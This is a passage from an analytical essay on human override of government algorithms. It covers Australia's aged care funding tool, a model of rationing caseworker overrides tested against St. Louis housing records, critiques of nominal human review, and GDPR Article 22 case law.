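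The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published findings on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the system unreasonably and hadn't adequately explained how answers turn into results. The department had also not complied with two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used averaged incomes to claim debts from welfare recipients. One was to give people plain-language explanations, a way to seek review and access to the rules. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman wasn't sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

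The Ombudsman's findings are strong evidence that people had trouble understanding and correcting the algorithm's results. They are weak evidence about accuracy, because the Ombudsman didn't test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how many people got a wrong one. The Ombudsman still recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. That recommendation doesn't depend on an error rate, because it is hard to defend making an official approve a plainly wrong result, even if such results are as rare as one in a thousand.

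### The case for consistency

The department argues in its defence that assessors had a lot of discretion under the old system and used it inconsistently. Greg Pugh, another official, told senators that people with similar clinical needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of packages at level four, the highest level, but as many as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Pugh took the $4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had been allocated more than they needed.

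The regional figures are fairly persuasive. Some places have older or sicker populations, but it would take a very large difference in health to explain a gap of that size. The unspent money is more ambiguous, because people may also leave it unspent when they can't find anyone to provide the care.

Consistency is a limited defence, though. The manual says that people with the same clinical characteristics will always get the same funding level. This is fair if the recorded characteristics include everything that should count, but otherwise the algorithm consistently treats people alike despite relevant differences. The Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) says that people with motor neurone disease don't get even minimal support. One plausible reason is that someone with the disease may manage most tasks on the day of the assessment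 but need help with nearly all of them within months. An assessor who has seen this happen could allow for it, much as Aristotle's judge corrects a law that fits a case badly.

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors raise a result, but not lower it, if they think the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. This makes sense as protection for the applicant being assessed, but when funds are limited it leaves less for other people. Suppose a region has $3 million, enough for 100 people at $30,000 each. If assessors raise 20 of them to $45,000, the extra $300,000 is money that ten people still on the waiting list would have received. Those ten people may have needed it less, but no assessor is with them to judge that.

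The bill has since stalled. Aged Care Insite reports that Labor, the governing party, moved to shut down debate on it, and that the government is releasing 32,000 new places this financial year after 83,000 extra places the year before. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee's interim report in November called for immediate legislation to allow overrides. The committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. Overrides can move a badly ranked person up the waiting list, but shortening the list requires more places or more money.

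The government has chosen something narrower. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year. Who benefits from the new route will depend largely on who can start a review. If applicants have to ask for one, it will mostly help people who know that their case is unusual and can argue it well. An assessor who could start one might do so for a confused applicant who hadn't realised that anything was wrong.

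### Fixed rules, possibly fitted to data

The Australian case is weaker evidence against optimisation than it looks, because the tool doesn't maximise anything. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, from Australia's national audit office (ANAO), describes it as using a "rules-based algorithm", which checks a person's answers against written criteria. Such a system can lose context without optimising in the strict sense, as the American caregiver system did when it recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

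The rules themselves may still have come from optimisation. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, its staff built the funding algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments in 2023 and refined it using over 200,000 from 2024–25. If they tried many possible cut-offs and kept those that best separated people with high care costs from people with low ones, the published criteria are an optimised rule with cost as its target variable, even though they look like ordinary regulations. But staff could also have had a panel of clinicians draft the criteria and used the data only to check how many people would fall into each level. The manual's description of the algorithm lists its aims as consistency, equity, public confidence, good outcomes and responsible spending, but does not name a target variable.

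Those large numbers are also weaker evidence of testing than they seem. The 22,000 assessments were trials of the questions, and the Ombudsman pointed out that they used earlier versions of the tool and were done under earlier legislation. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials had neither audited the algorithm nor consulted anyone on its final version. Experts writing in Aged Care Insite add that no studies show how well these assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them. They also worry that errors in the tool's 11 clinical tests compound. Errors in different tests can also cancel out, though, and such errors matter most for people close to a cut-off.

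The decision to ban overrides is separate from how the department made its rules. A government could ban or allow overrides whether it used these rules, a trained model or a paper checklist.

### A caseworker with one override

Most institutions would find it hard to allow unlimited overrides, because each one uses up housing or money, or makes managers less willing to approve another. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) ask how a caseworker should use a small number of overrides.

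In one model, a housing place becomes available in each period and two households need it. The default rule gives it to whichever household is worse off. A caseworker can override the rule and give the place to the other household, which raises total welfare if that household would gain more. Suppose the Adeyemis have a welfare of 20 and would gain 5 from the place, while the Browns have a welfare of 40 and would gain 17. Giving the place to the Browns adds 12 more to total welfare than following the default. If the Adeyemis would gain 17 and the Browns 5, the power to override adds nothing, because the default already does the most good. The model assumes that a household's welfare is unrelated to how much it would gain, so an override is useful in half of all periods.

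Suppose that there are two days, that the caseworker has one override, and that useful exceptions are worth 10 on average.

1. On the second day, she has no reason to save the override, so she uses it if a useful exception arises.
2. There is a one-half chance of that, so an override that she still has on the second day is worth, on average,

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = 5.$$

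3. On the first day, using the override means giving up this 5. She should therefore use it only if the exception in front of her is worth at least 5.

The same reasoning works for any number of days and overrides. If $V(\tau, k)$ is the most welfare she can expect with $\tau$ days and $k$ overrides left, her threshold is

$$V(\tau - 1, k) - V(\tau - 1, k - 1),$$

which is how much better off she would be tomorrow with the override still in hand.

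Suppose each useful exception is equally likely to be worth 2 or 18. With two days to go, she can expect to gain 7.5 if she uses the override on the first useful exception. If she follows the threshold instead, she passes up an exception worth 2 on the first day and can expect to gain 8.25. With three days to go, an override saved on the first day is therefore worth 8.25, which becomes her threshold for that day.

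How often she uses an override early depends on how the gains are spread out:

| Possible gains from a useful exception | Threshold on the first of two days | Chance that she overrides that day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 12, equally likely | 5 | 50% |
| 2 or 18, equally likely | 5 | 25% |
| 20 or 180, equally likely | 50 | 25% |
| 1 (nine times in ten) or 91 (one in ten) | 5 | 5% |

Multiplying all the gains by ten changes the caseworker's threshold for an override but not her decisions. Pokharel and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which also covers adding a fixed amount to every household's benefit. The caseworker's decisions depend on the shape of the distribution of gains. She should use her overrides readily if she sees many similar exceptions, but save them if she occasionally sees a disaster she could prevent.

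### Housing placements in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless households in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed each household in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They had no scoring formula then, so there was no computed result to override. The researchers created one afterwards by fitting a small decision tree to the caseworkers' placements, using 34 facts about each household. They counted a placement as an override when it differed from the tree's prediction.

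Overrides varied with the supply of places. The odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing were 19 per cent lower after a week in which about four more households than usual had left transitional housing. They were 16 per cent higher after a week in which about six more households than usual had left the shelters. Overrides in the other direction showed the reverse pattern, although the link with departures from transitional housing was weak. The odds of an override were also 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41 per cent lower in December than in October, when the federal financial year begins.

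This fits a model in which caseworkers ration their exceptions, but it also fits simpler explanations. Caseworkers may just put people where there is room. Households that wait over a weekend may be in a worse state by Monday, so more of them are unusual cases. Pokharel and colleagues accept that their data can't rule this out and call the capacity results a consistency check. The differences may also not all be overrides, since some may come from facts that the tree didn't have and others from caseworkers being inconsistent. The study shows that departures from the usual pattern follow supply and the calendar, but not whether they helped anyone.

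### What a second objective leaves out

The caseworker in the model is also optimising. The default rule serves whoever is worst off, and she uses her overrides to raise total welfare. If she could put a number on each household's gain, the council's software could apply the threshold for her. The model therefore covers how to ration exceptions once somebody knows their value, while critics of optimisation are mostly concerned with how the caseworker works out that value.

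It also assumes that the default rule correctly identifies the worst-off household, which would mean that every override takes a place from the people in greatest need. But most Australian critics think the tool misjudges need, and they want assessors to correct it so that help goes to the people the scheme was meant for. Irene's caseworker likewise thinks the rule is mistaken, because she believes Irene would fare worse than Colin without the flat. The arithmetic can include such cases if we count the value of an override as the benefit of correcting a mistake, but then the caseworker is trying to serve the council's original goal, not a rival one.

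The caseworker may also be wrong. In the model, an override never makes things worse, but most of the bail judges who overruled a risk score did worse than the score. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that a caseworker unsure of the gain could apply the threshold to her best estimate of it. This would work if her estimates were unbiased, but a caseworker who always overestimates the gain for people she likes would use up her overrides on them.

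Rationing overrides can also make a decision depend on when someone applies. Suppose an exception for Irene is worth 4. The caseworker should refuse her and save the override if she applies on the first day, but grant it if she applies on the second, even though her circumstances and her sister's ticket are the same on both days. A council that wants the greatest total benefit from a fixed number of exceptions has to accept this. But if Irene is entitled to have the council consider her sister's departure, it's odd to tell her that it counted for less because she applied on the first day. The council could avoid some of this by requiring strong reasons instead of fixing the number of exceptions, though scarce flats would still make its decisions depend on who else had applied that week.

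### When review is only a formality

Even a broad power to override an algorithm achieves little if people don't use it properly. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made this argument in 2022 after reviewing 41 policies that called for human oversight. He argued that people generally can't do what these policies expect. They follow an algorithm's bad advice or reject its good advice, and they have trouble telling the two apart. He thought the policies could also do harm, because a government can use the presence of a human reviewer to justify a faulty algorithm and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

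People tend to defer to computer-generated results because the results appear neutral, as Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* discusses. A reviewer with 60 files to approve in a morning would have little choice but to defer even without this tendency. Australia's assessment delegates come close to what Green feared, because they are formally responsible for a funding level that the law forbids them to change. The difference is that the law would hold them to the algorithm's result even if they spotted every mistake in it.

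But oversight is weaker in some settings than in others. A reviewer needs time to look at the case, information the algorithm lacked, and authority to change the result. Australian assessors often have the time and information, since they may spend hours in someone's home, but they lack the authority. The bail judges had authority but very little time. The child protection teams in the trial by Grimon and Mills had authority and useful information, and seeing a score helped them protect children even though they had only a few minutes for each report. That trial, which came after Green's review, suggests that his first claim is too general.

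Reviewing results takes a lot of staff time. If Australia carried out 200,000 assessments a year and gave every one a second assessment lasting three hours, it would need about 350 full-time reviewers. If assessors referred only the 2 per cent of cases that troubled them most, and each took three hours, seven reviewers could manage. A referral system misses cases where the assessor hasn't noticed a problem, so the department would also need to check some results at random.

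Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and that the public should be able to examine both. Australia could collect such evidence without changing the law. Each assessor would write down the funding level she thought right, with her reasons, before running the algorithm. Independent clinicians could then reassess a random sample of the people for whom the two levels differed, without knowing which level came from the assessor and which from the algorithm. If the clinicians mostly sided with the assessors, the case for an override would be much stronger. If the assessors disagreed with one another as much as with the algorithm, the department's worry about inconsistency would look justified.

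### Article 22 and its case law

European law tries to distinguish real human decisions from nominal ones. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to face a significant decision made solely by automated processing. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, put their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

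An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "approve". Guidance from European data protection authorities requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all relevant data. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app after software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic.

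The European Court of Justice went further later that year in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By this reasoning, a company that sold the council its vulnerability score could be making an automated decision about Irene, even if a caseworker signed every letting.

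In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. It said that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit-check company had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that the company could explain how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court has to see the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

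In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. This would make it easier to automate decisions about customers. The proposal kept the exception that matters most for public services, which covers decisions that a law authorises. A European government could use it to let an algorithm set an older person's level of care. The law would have to include safeguards, and the regulation's preamble lists human intervention among the expected safeguards. But a preamble isn't binding in the way an article is, so Article 22 doesn't clearly guarantee that the official who met the applicant could change the result.
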